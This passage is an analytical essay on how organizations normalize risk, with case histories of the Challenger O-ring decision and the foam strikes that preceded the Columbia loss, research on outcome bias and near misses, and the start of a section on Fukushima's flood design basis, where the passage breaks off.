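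Feynman did not object to tolerating damage in itself. He noted that the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft engines, was considering rules that would account for how long a crack takes to grow before a part breaks. The agency would allow this only for thoroughly tested materials and for models used within a known range of experience.

### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch the next morning would be about 26°F. They told NASA they were concerned, and that evening 34 people in Utah, at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida joined a teleconference. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reproduces much of their testimony.

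Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would seal more slowly, perhaps so slowly that the secondary ring could no longer back up the primary. He compared sealing with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching below 53°F. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly was asked to quantify his concern and said he could not. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA had no temperature limit for the joint and had flown 24 times under its existing criteria. None of those flights had launched with joints colder than 53°F. Mulloy also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new limit on the eve of a launch, and that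 NASA might then have to wait until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson made their case again and gave up when nobody responded. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation. When the conference resumed, Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, read out the reasons for launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

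Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and the company could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. Lund did not notice at the time that the roles had switched, but Boisjoly did. In Boisjoly's account, the engineers had to show "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe.

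Vaughan's explanation does not depend on bad faith. NASA's engineering tradition required quantitative evidence, not hunches, for any recommendation. This rule protects the crew when the recommendation is to launch, because the shuttle stays on the ground if the evidence is weak. But the participants also applied it to a recommendation to wait, so weak evidence for waiting meant that the shuttle flew.

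### Wrongdoing, groupthink and drift

Vaughan at first expected to find knowing wrongdoing. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the official report had led her to picture "amoral, calculating managers" who broke rules to meet a schedule. Managers who knowingly broke rules to go ahead with a dangerous launch would have had no need to normalize anything. Vaughan checked three of the most controversial apparent violations against NASA's procedures and concluded that all three complied. For example, when Mulloy testified that he had waived the launch constraint, members of the Commission thought he meant that he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a document that allowed an exception after an additional review. The phrase "acceptable risk," which had startled Feynman, appeared in the charts for many other parts of the shuttle because, under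 a 1981 NASA procedure, engineers had to judge the remaining risks before each flight.

Groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for members of a close-knit group suppressing their doubts to preserve agreement, could explain the silence at the end of the telephone conference. It fits the preceding years less well, because Ray and others had objected in writing and reviewers expected to challenge one another's analysis. Normalization of deviance can affect even people who argue freely, if they argue from a standard that has already been loosened.

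In the 1990s, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described another process, in which pressure to save money and effort gradually pushes everyday work toward the boundary of safe operation. Sidney Dekker later wrote a book on this "drift into failure." Drift can occur without any meeting or decision, as when a maintenance crew slowly allows longer intervals between inspections. Normalization of deviance, in Vaughan's original sense, happens in the decisions themselves. The two can occur together, and NASA was under cost and schedule pressure. Writing about hospitals in *How Harnessing Patient Voice Can Identify Drift towards Boundaries of Acceptable Performance*, Wiig et al. warn that organizations that do not keep assessing their performance cannot tell how close they are to the boundary until it is too late.

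### Vaughan against the Commission

The Commission, chaired by former Attorney General William Rogers, concluded that NASA and Thiokol had failed to respond to warnings from their own engineers. It adopted Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette and wrote that both organizations had accepted growing risk "apparently because they 'got away with it last time.'"

Vaughan drew on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and on transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, nearly 60 percent of them with people who had never testified in public. She told Times Higher Education that the hearings had under-represented working engineers. Her conclusion was "mistake, not misconduct." The Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had prepared the risk assessments for earlier flights and recommended flying. Vaughan attributes those earlier recommendations to three causes working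 together. Repeatedly accepting the joint built up a shared belief that it was safe. Budget cuts and an ambitious schedule made compromises on safety feel like ordinary engineering. Senior reviewers depended on summaries from below, so some of the doubts were lost at each level without anyone needing to hide them.

The pattern of the damage also misled people. Clean flights followed damaged ones, which suggested that the repairs had worked. The cold before 51-C seemed too unusual to happen again. Eight of the nine flights between 51-C and Challenger came back with some erosion or heating of the seals, and frequent damage began to look normal for the joint. In *System Effects*, Vaughan also faults the Commission for blaming middle managers but not the White House and Congress, whose budget decisions had created much of the pressure.

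Some of her corrections to the Commission are weaker than others. She accuses it of misreporting Ray's 1977 memo, which called "no change" unacceptable but did not condemn the design itself. But the Commission's chapter on the joint quotes the memo correctly, and one of the later memos that Ray drafted called Thiokol's defense of the design "completely unacceptable." She also reads Boisjoly's warning of a "catastrophe" in July 1985 as routine language, because NASA used the word as a formal category for the effects of failure. In the same memo, however, Boisjoly wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hard to read as routine. She also holds that managers followed every rule for deciding on a launch. But the Commission found that NASA required launch constraints to be reported to the next level up, and officials there never heard of this one.

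Vaughan objects to Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette because the engineers had analyzed the damage and were not simply trusting to luck. Yet she lists the success of later missions, along with the analysis, among the reasons they were convinced the risk was acceptable. The flights also continued after the analysis failed on 51-B. Feynman's comparison is unfair to how the engineers were thinking, but he was right that they could learn little about the next launch from a safe return.

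### Did the managers know?

Other critics think that Vaughan lets the managers off too lightly. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents* that she had substituted culture for power. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, opposed the launch that night and later told the story in a memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009). Both men believed that managers knowingly used their authority to get the answer they wanted.

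McDonald's testimony to the Commission supports part of this. While his colleagues in Utah conferred, he told Mulloy that he understood the motor to be qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy answered that the limit referred to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine," because that much fuel would barely cool even after several hours at 100 below zero. He added that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, to say that bad weather at sea might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but he did not mention the argument about the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the O-ring matter was for his own level to decide, had already been settled, and had violated no launch criterion. William Lucas, Marshall's director, said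 that he would have objected had he known that Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch almost unanimously.

Vaughan acknowledges that power mattered. She describes how angry Marshall managers intimidated the engineers, and how a Thiokol executive who knew little about the technology took charge of the company's private discussion. But she argues that the managers believed the joint was safe. They could have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50 degrees, so they had little reason to risk a morning launch. During Thiokol's private discussion, the top Marshall decision maker was listing the people to call in order to cancel the launch.

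These facts suggest that managers did not launch a shuttle they thought was unsafe, but they could still have used their rank to avoid finding out whether it was. People can use their power to steer a discussion and still sincerely believe its outcome. The testimony from that night fits this explanation better than deliberate recklessness or innocent error.

### Evidence from other industries

Safety researchers have since applied Vaughan's term to hospitals, oil refineries, airlines and nuclear plants. In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) searched four databases and found 33 papers on high-risk industries that met their criteria. The main themes were a growing tolerance of risk, production pressure, organizational culture and the absence of bad consequences. The reviewers used these themes to build a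 preliminary model of how normalization of deviance develops and spreads.

The review is better evidence of how researchers use the idea than of how often the process happens or how strongly it contributes to accidents. Most of the 33 papers were conceptual. The reviewers did not grade the papers' quality because they thought the usual tools did not suit conceptual papers and case studies, and they treated inclusion in the databases as a sufficient standard. They could not obtain the full text of 20 other candidates. They also looked for papers that used the term or a close relative of it. That search would miss organizations that accepted small deviations, learned from them and never had an accident, so it cannot show how often accepting deviations leads to disaster.

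The meaning of the term has also shifted. Sedlar and colleagues describe people who repeatedly depart from standard procedures, suffer no harm and grow less sensitive to the risk. A nurse who skips a check because skipping it has never hurt a patient fits that description. In Vaughan's account, NASA's engineers followed their procedures, and the deviation was in the O-rings. Training people to follow the rules might help in the nurse's case but would have done little about the O-rings.

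### The moving limit and the burden of proof

NASA's tracking system followed up only anomalies outside the "data base" of earlier flights. Once a shuttle had survived a certain amount of damage, similar damage on a later flight counted as ordinary experience, so the limit of acceptable damage rose. Robert Hotz, a member of the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that the limit for flight had been raised as the erosion got worse, and Mulloy agreed that this was true of the nozzle ring that had never sealed.

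Feynman found the same habit in the shuttle's main engines, which a different group of engineers looked after. Under the original rule, NASA could certify a part for a given running time only if two samples had each run twice that long without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA set the limit for a set of blades at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest crack. Officials then counted only broken blades as failures, and by that definition no engine had failed.

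Thiokol's engineers used the same kind of limit on the night before the launch. They set a minimum of 53°F because that was the temperature of 51-C, the coldest flight so far and the one that had frightened them most. They had no test showing that 53 was safe or that 50 was not. This weakened their argument, and it was fair for Mulloy to ask whether the joint really needed 53 degrees. But that did not mean NASA could fly at any lower temperature. McDonald could see why Marshall disputed 53 but not how it could accept anything below 40.

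Under the normal burden of proof, the engineers' uncertainty would have been enough to stop the launch, because nobody could show that the joint would seal at 31°F. But the burden was reversed, so the engineers had to prove that the joint would fail, and no such proof existed. In the hearings, Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof that the cold would make the seals fail would have been wrong, since five of Challenger's six field joints held.

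## Near misses counted as successes: the foam strikes before Columbia

After the Challenger accident, NASA took 32 months to redesign and requalify the solid rocket boosters before launching another shuttle. Debris, most of it probably foam from the external tank, had also hit the orbiter on every flight since the first, which violated the design requirements. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Report Volume I* (2003), traced the history of the foam losses and concluded that NASA had normalized them in Vaughan's sense. Thiokol's engineers had at least calculated how far an O-ring might erode. NASA analyzed the foam much less and relied more on the fact that earlier orbiters had returned safely.

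### The no-debris requirement

The external tank held liquid oxygen at −297°F and liquid hydrogen at −423°F. Without insulation, the propellants would have boiled, and ice would have formed on the outside that could have broken off at launch and hit the orbiter. Machines therefore sprayed an inch or two of foam over most of the tank, and workers built up thicker pieces by hand around its fittings. Two of these pieces, the bipod ramps, covered the fittings that attached the front of the orbiter to the tank.

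The original specification allowed no debris to come off the critical zone of the tank, apart from material that heating normally wore away. The orbiter's designers relied on this, so they required its heat shield, made of tiles on the belly and carbon panels on the front edges of the wings, to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a penny dropped from one foot. Parts of the shield were soft enough to mark with a thumbnail.

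Columbia returned from its first flight, in 1981, with so much debris damage that workers replaced more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterward that they would have had a hard time clearing the flight if they had known what the tank would shed. No later mission met the debris requirement either. Photographs helped show whether foam was lost on 79 missions, and foam was missing on 65 of them. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 pits in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across.

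In 1986 Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, cited the foam to the commission investigating Challenger as an example of how well the program managed risk. Pieces up to a foot long had come off a series of tanks and damaged an orbiter. Aldrich described how the program had found the cause with a camera and discussed which damage it could repair.

### From hazard to maintenance

NASA's procedures included a safeguard against forgetting such problems. If reviewers declared an event an In-Flight Anomaly, a named part of the organization had to fix the problem before the next launch or show that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. Other terms described how worrying an event was:

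- *Out-of-family* events fell outside the expected range or had not happened before.
- *In-family* events had happened before, and engineers had analyzed and understood them.
- An *accepted risk* was a known and understood threat that NASA could not completely eliminate but considered unlikely to recur.
- *No safety-of-flight issue* meant that the threat was known and understood and did not endanger the crew or vehicle.

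The last three required NASA to understand the problem, but it did not know why the foam came off. Tests after the Columbia accident ruled out mechanisms that engineers had thought were a prime cause, and dissections of unused ramps revealed hidden flaws. For an accepted risk, the circumstances also had to be unlikely to recur, but foam came off on most flights.

The left bipod ramp shed some of the largest pieces. Nobody ever saw the right ramp lose foam. The table lists every known loss.

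| Flight | Launch | Foam lost at the left ramp | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7 | June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Repaired the orbiter and closed the anomaly |
| STS-32R | January 1990 | Part of a gap up to 28 inches across | Made small vent holes in nearby foam |
| STS-50 | June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | One office accepted the risk; another found no safety issue |
| STS-52 | October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | None, because nobody noticed |
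| STS-62 | March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | None, because nobody noticed |
| STS-112 | October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Ordered a study but declared no anomaly |
| STS-107 | January 2003 | About 21–27 by 12–18 inches | Judged it a maintenance issue; Columbia was lost |

After STS-7, managers reported the foam anomaly closed because technicians had repaired the tiles. The paperwork included no fix for the foam loss that had damaged them. In 1990 NASA began calling foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning that it added to the work of preparing an orbiter for its next flight. STS-45, launched in 1992, was the first mission to fly before NASA had closed the foam anomaly from an earlier flight, STS-42. By 1993 reviewers were closing foam anomalies partly because they considered the debris "in-family," or within past experience.

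NASA did try to reduce foam shedding. After STS-87, launched in November 1997, returned with 308 hits, 109 of them larger than an inch, engineers classified the damage as out-of-family. They linked it to a recent change in the gas used to spray the foam by machine, which also raised later estimates of the shuttle's risk. Over the next nine missions, they thinned the foam on the affected panels and added vent holes. The program then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level," roughly the level before the change. This episode did not involve the bipod ramps, because workers still sprayed them by hand with the old gas.

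In 1990, the engineers Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated a chance of about 1 in 1,000 per mission that failed tiles would destroy an orbiter, with debris accounting for about 40 percent of that risk. They also found that about 15 percent of the tile area carried 85 percent of the risk, so the danger from a debris strike depended heavily on where it hit. NASA praised the study, but the Board thought the agency had not fully used it.

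### The 707 hits on Atlantis

NASA's closest call with debris before Columbia was STS-27R in December 1988, the second flight after Challenger. About 85 seconds after launch, a large piece of debris hit Atlantis. It probably came from the insulation on the nose of the right booster, not from the foam on the external tank. Mission Control asked the crew to look at the damage with a camera on the orbiter's robotic arm. Robert Gibson, the commander, recalled that Atlantis looked "like it had been blasted by a shotgun."

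Inspectors counted 707 hits after landing, 298 of them more than an inch across. One tile was missing, which had exposed the orbiter's skin to the heat of re-entry. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminum plate that held an antenna. Gibson told the Board that without the plate, hot gas might have burned through.

NASA fixed one source of debris by putting a better material on the booster nose, and it closed the anomaly before the next flight. But investigators had also recommended that the program work to eliminate other sources and keep better records of tile damage. Fourteen years later, managers judged the strike on Columbia without treating Atlantis as a warning. Atlantis had survived because of where the missing tile was, so its survival was not evidence that an orbiter could survive losing a tile elsewhere.

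### The flight rationale of October 2002

NASA numbered missions when it planned them, so the delayed STS-107 flew after STS-112 and STS-113. On October 7, 2002, 33 seconds into STS-112, a chunk of the left bipod ramp broke off and hit the ring that attached a booster to the tank, gouging the ring's insulation. The group that reviewed launch photographs recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had for every earlier ramp loss it knew about. At a meeting chaired by the program manager, Ron Dittemore, the program instead asked the tank project to find the cause and a remedy by December 5. That deadline fell after the planned November 10 launch of STS-113, and it later slipped until after STS-107 as well.

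On October 31, Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for flying STS-113 at its Flight Readiness Review. His first reason was that foam had not caused serious damage to an orbiter "in 112 flights," including three with known losses from a bipod ramp. By the count that makes STS-107 the 113th flight, only 111 had taken place, and one of those was Challenger, whose orbiter nobody could inspect on its return. The larger mistake was to count flights that had kept their ramps intact, since they could show little about what a large piece of ramp would do to a wing. NASA knew of four flights that had lost one, including STS-112, and two more were visible in its own pictures, but nobody had spotted them.

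Smelser also said that the way workers finished the ramp had not changed since STS-54, and that the design, process and equipment had not changed over the last 60 tanks. These statements were false. The ramp design had changed with the 76th tank, which mattered because the argument depended on the next ramp being like the earlier ones.

Also according to the slides, the workers all had over 20 years of experience, and the work required craftsmanship and approved methods. This may well have been true, but the same workers had made the ramp that broke on STS-112.

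Finally, Smelser said that the probability of losing foam was no higher or lower than on previous flights, so the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk." The Board pointed out that this could equally mean the next flight was as likely to lose foam as the earlier ones. Nobody had shown that the earlier level of risk was acceptable. The presentation compared the next tank with previous tanks rather than with the requirement that the tank shed no debris.

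NASA's headquarters safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that foam would not come off the same area. It had counted losses over 61 flights and combined the left and right ramps, so it probably calculated one loss in 122, or slightly under 1 percent. Nobody had ever seen the right ramp lose foam, so including it halved the apparent risk. The 61 flights also began after STS-50, which left out the three earlier losses NASA knew about. The calculation treated flights without usable pictures as though their ramps had stayed intact.

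The Board later found seven foam losses from the left ramp in the 72 flights with adequate pictures, or about 10 percent. Without Columbia's last flight, the rate was six in 71, or 8.5 percent. Without the two losses that NASA had overlooked as well, it was four in 71, or 5.6 percent, still several times the safety office's estimate.

Some reviewers objected. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, questioned the reasoning and asked for a hazard assessment. An engineering manager wrote in an email that the tank project was criticized severely for claiming that foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue. The reviewers instead classified the foam loss as an "accepted risk," which was more honest because it admitted that the foam was dangerous. But they approved the launch without changing the tank or updating the hazard report, which had been written after STS-50, ten years earlier.

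The schedule may have influenced them. STS-113 was to bring home a space station crew approaching its 180-day limit in orbit. NASA was also trying to launch Node 2, a section of the space station, by February 19, 2004, and headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, while many of their staff said they felt it. The Board believed the staff, but it could say only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions about foam. NASA's reasoning about foam had been getting looser since well before it set the Node 2 date.

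### Assessing the strike on Columbia

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. Reviewers noticed the foam strike on launch film the next morning. They had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in the ascent, and no camera showed the impact clearly, partly because one was out of focus. Engineers for United Space Alliance, the main shuttle contractor, classified the strike as out-of-family, but managers saw no need for engineers to work on it over the holiday weekend. Some Boeing engineers worked on it anyway and made remarkably accurate estimates of the piece's size and its speed, which was about 750 feet per second.

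Later estimates put the piece at about 1,200 cubic inches. At the foam density engineers used, it weighed about 1.7 pounds. At the roughly 775 feet per second the Board later calculated, it carried about 15,000 foot-pounds of energy, more than two million times what the heat shield was required to withstand. The panels were much tougher than required, but nobody had tested them against a comparable impact.

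To predict the damage to the tiles, Boeing used Crater, a formula that engineers had adapted from an Apollo-era equation for micrometeoroid impacts:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ₁^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρ₂^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, L, d and ρ₁ are the length, diameter and density of the projectile, and V is its speed at right angles to the surface. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρ₂ are the strength and density of the tile. In tests with small pieces, the formula had always predicted more damage than occurred, so engineers called it "conservative."

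The largest test pieces had a volume of three cubic inches, about 1/400 of the piece that hit Columbia. The longest test cylinder was 3 inches long and three-eighths of an inch across, while the engineers modeled Columbia's foam as a cylinder 20 inches long and 6 inches across. At the same speed and density, the Crater formula predicts a hole nearly 11 times as deep for the larger cylinder, but no test had checked whether the formula worked at that size. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it for Columbia.

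Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team decided that the real hole would be shallower, partly because Crater had overestimated damage in the small tests and partly because the formula did not allow for the denser layer at the bottom of a tile. The second reason was physically sound. But the first depended on Crater also overestimating damage from a projectile far outside its tested range, which the tests could not show.

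The foam had hit a carbon panel. The team estimated damage to the panels with a similar formula, developed from tests with small cylinders of ice. By this formula, ice would pierce a panel at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one of the team's 15 scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not pierce one and concentrated on the tiles. After the accident, investigators fired foam at panels from the wing. The results, listed in Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, ranged from cracks to a 16-by-17-inch hole.

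### Three requests for pictures

Engineers could have replaced some of this guesswork with photographs, because the military had equipment that could photograph an orbiter in space. Shuttle staff asked for such pictures three times. Bob Page, who led the photo reviewers, asked on the second day of the flight. Bob White, a United Space Alliance manager, asked on the sixth day on behalf of employees on the Debris Assessment Team, the group analyzing the strike. That afternoon the team asked its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, to make a formal request. Rocha sent it through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers took it as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

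On the morning of the seventh day, Wayne Hale, a launch manager, asked the Defense Department to begin planning for pictures. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and they had said no, but she did not ask the engineers who were analyzing the strike. According to notes from the time, Ham said that even if pictures showed damage, nothing could be done about it. She was also concerned about interrupting the science experiments. No one in the chain of command for the flight had the security clearance to know how good the pictures could be.

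The engineers learned that they needed a "mandatory" reason to get pictures, but without pictures they could not show that the damage was serious enough to make the pictures mandatory. Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it, and later explained that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. As with Challenger, engineers had to show that the vehicle was unsafe, a reversal of the proper burden of proof. NASA now uses this episode to train its managers. Its case study for group discussion, *Columbia's Last Mission*, pauses with Rocha wondering whether to press "send."

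Earlier flights shaped the managers' expectations. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist the managers trusted, wrote that foam could damage certain tiles badly enough to destroy the orbiter. But the two or three earlier pieces of similar size had only gouged a few tiles, and he expected the same this time. He was not an expert on the carbon panels. On the night of January 23, a flight director told the crew about the strike in case a reporter brought it up, describing it as "not even worth mentioning" because it had happened on other flights. The next day, after hearing that the analysis showed no risk of a burn-through, Ham asked, "We've seen pieces of this size before haven't we?" The official minutes did not include any of this discussion.

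The Debris Assessment Team found no safety-of-flight issue, and Rocha accepted that conclusion on January 26. The managers did not overrule engineers who were predicting disaster. But the team had based its conclusion on an uncertain analysis and had wanted pictures to check it. Managers heard the conclusion without most of the uncertainty and asked no technical questions about it.

The Board found that if managers had established before the seventh day of the flight that the damage was potentially catastrophic, NASA might have been able to prepare Atlantis quickly enough to rescue the crew. The astronauts might also have tried a repair in orbit, which NASA rated as high risk. Neither option was certain to work, but managers had assumed that nothing could be done.

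### Judging decisions by their results

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision maker could have known at the time. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in five experiments with undergraduates in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation to relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Students judged the decision more favorably when they read that the operation had succeeded than when the patient had died.

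Results can sometimes be evidence of something people could not see. Customers who get food poisoning from a restaurant may reasonably suspect that something was wrong in the kitchen. Baron and Hershey ruled out this reason for relying on results by telling the students everything the doctor knew. When asked, the students said that outcomes should not affect their judgment, but the outcomes affected it anyway. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first experiment in 2023 with nearly 700 people online and found the same bias.

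Outcome bias is also likely to make readers who know that Columbia broke up think worse of Ham's decisions than they would have if it had landed. But some of the evidence dates from before anyone knew the outcome. Engineers asked for pictures while Columbia was still in orbit. On January 21, after rereading the case for flying STS-113, Ham emailed Dittemore that the "rationale was lousy then and still is." Both had attended the October review without challenging the rationale. Ham's immediate concern was that a poor rationale could delay the next launch, which she was also helping to manage.

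### Experiments on near misses

Outcome bias can make a poor decision look good when it ends in a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to judge a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Both groups rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure.

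In later experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested how near misses affect people's next decisions. Participants decided whether to risk driving a simulated Mars rover in bad weather. Everyone saw the same data on how often rovers failed, but those who also read about earlier near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. The researchers distinguished the calculated risk, which was the same for both groups, from how risky the situation felt, which was lower for those who had read about the near misses.

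Some learning from near misses is rational. People who do not know how dangerous something is should worry somewhat less after surviving it several times, as the calculations about clean records show. But someone who already knows the odds of a coin toss should not change them after a few lucky tosses. The experiment is hard to apply to NASA because the shuttle's managers did not know the odds. A harmless foam strike did give them some information, but they took too much reassurance from it.

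The same researchers found the effect with hurricanes, reporting in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) that information about past near misses can lower people's sense of risk. Both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against a flood or hurricane if they had experienced a near miss, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011).

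A near miss can reassure or alarm people, depending on how they interpret it. An article in Crisis Response Journal distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which make a system look strong, from "vulnerable" ones, which make it look weak. After a hurricane weakens just before reaching a city, residents may conclude that storms never do much harm there, or that a slightly stronger wind would have wrecked their homes.

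*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested how people respond to near misses, using scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who see near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks, while people who see them as disasters that almost happened are more inclined to take precautions, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). STS-112 could have been read either way. The foam hit a booster ring instead of the orbiter, which showed that a chunk of the ramp could miss the wing, but also that a chunk could come off and hit something.

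In two further experiments, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told some participants about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences. These participants were less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane than those who had heard nothing or had heard about a near miss with obvious harm. Their general willingness to take risks did not differ, but they felt more optimistic, which accounted for part of the difference in their choices. Most of these results come from one team, so independent replication would make them more convincing.

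### Airlines, and the limits of the laboratory

In these experiments, individuals usually make a single decision about an imaginary hazard, with little to lose. The researchers often tell them the odds and describe the near miss. NASA's staff had to notice the lost foam themselves, and they overlooked it on STS-52 and STS-62. Their decisions also passed through meetings, forms and several levels of management over 20 years. An experiment can show that a reassuring near miss makes people bolder, but not how much of NASA's behavior this explains, compared with budget cuts or the wish to launch on time. An organization might also correct its members' mistakes, for example by requiring a formal investigation of every near miss, as the In-Flight Anomaly rule was supposed to do.

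Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) looked for the effect in real organizations in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*. They used US airline data from 1990 to 2007 and a regression that compares each airline with its own record at other times. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses with obvious signs of danger. They did not improve after near misses without such signs, even though those could also have contained useful warnings.

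This finding fits the experiments and comes from organizations whose mistakes had real consequences. It is weaker evidence about cause, because the researchers could not assign near misses to airlines at random. For instance, an airline that was becoming more careful might report more near misses even if its flights were no more dangerous. Airlines also fly far more often than the shuttle did, which gives them many more chances to learn.

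### What was in the shuttle's record

Small pieces of foam had hit orbiters on many flights without destroying one, so the risk from a typical small hit must have been very low. Schomburg's reasoning was sound for these hits. But counting flights grouped them with the much rarer large hits, which posed the danger.

A better estimate would separate how often the ramp lost a piece from how likely such a piece was to destroy the orbiter. Before STS-113, NASA knew of four losses in 71 flights with adequate pictures, or 5.6 percent. None of the four had destroyed an orbiter, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 6 chance that the next one would. Multiplying the two gives about 0.9 percent per flight. Counting the two losses that NASA had missed raises the rate of foam loss to 8.5 percent and lowers the chance of destruction to 1 in 8, which gives about 1.1 percent. These estimates are rough, and starting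 from the Jeffreys prior would cut them by nearly half. An engineer who knew the strength of the panels could reasonably have started with an even lower probability. But this method could not have produced "no added risk", because every additional loss of foam would have raised the estimate of how often the danger arose.

In September 2001 William Readdy, a senior NASA official, testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five, and called its "record of success" a testament to the people who ran it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board quoted the testimony to illustrate NASA's assumptions at the time. Readdy was describing the preceding decade, so his record of success included flights such as STS-50 and STS-87, even though no flight had met the original requirement that the tank shed no debris.

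The slide's 112 flights also covered more than one ramp design. The ramp changed with the 76th tank, and STS-112 used the 115th, so at most 40 of the tanks flown by October 2002 had the newer version. By the rule of three, 40 flights without a disaster could not exclude a risk of one in 13, and the ramp had broken on the most recent of those flights.

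## A record shorter than the hazard: Fukushima

NASA misread the damage from repeated foam strikes before the loss of Columbia, but Fukushima Daiichi had no comparable history of damage. Unit 1 joined the power grid in November 1970, and in the next 40 years no tsunami reached the reactor buildings. The plant's designers had also checked about 400 years of earthquake records and found no great earthquake off that stretch of coast. But neither record was long enough to rule out a flood that comes once in a thousand years, and from 2002 TEPCO had evidence beyond those two records.

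### Return periods and the design basis

A return period is the average time between events of a given size. An event with a return period of T years has a chance of 1/T of happening in any one year. If the years are independent, the chance of t quiet years in a row is

(1 − 1/T)ᵗ.

The chance of going 40 years without a thousand-year flood is 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96 percent. The chance of going 400 years without one is about 67 percent. So even at a site exposed to such floods, four centuries of written records would probably not include one.

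| Return period | Chance that 40 years contain no such event | Chance that 400 years contain none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 67% | 2% |
| 1,000 years | 96% | 67% |
| 10,000 years | 99.6% | 96% |

By the rule of three, 400 years without a flood rule out only floods that come more often than about once in 133 years. The rule also assumes that events are independent, which may be wrong for earthquakes and may lead it to understate the risk. Some seismologists regard a long quiet period on one stretch of a plate boundary, which they call a seismic gap, as a sign that strain is building up there.

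The design basis of a plant is the most severe event that its engineers build it to withstand. For natural hazards at nuclear plants, the IAEA gives a return period of about 10,000 years as the usual standard. A four-century record covers 4 percent of that, so designers have to supplement it with geological traces of events older than writing or with evidence from similar places elsewhere in the world. In the 1960s and 1970s, they commonly started from the historical record and added a margin by raising the largest recorded magnitude and assuming that the earthquake would strike at the closest point to the site. For the first units at Fukushima Daiichi, the designers relied mainly on regional history and left out the margin.

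A missing safety margin matters more for flooding than for earthquake shaking. In 2011 the ground under Units 2, 3 and 5 shook harder from east to west than even TEPCO's revised design values allowed, yet the IAEA found no serious damage to safety equipment from the shaking. Because of Japanese rules, the buildings were strong enough to absorb the excess. Flooding has what engineers call a cliff edge. Water does nothing to the buildings while it stays just below ground level, but if it rises a little above that, it can run into the basements and flood the switchboards.

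### Three meters

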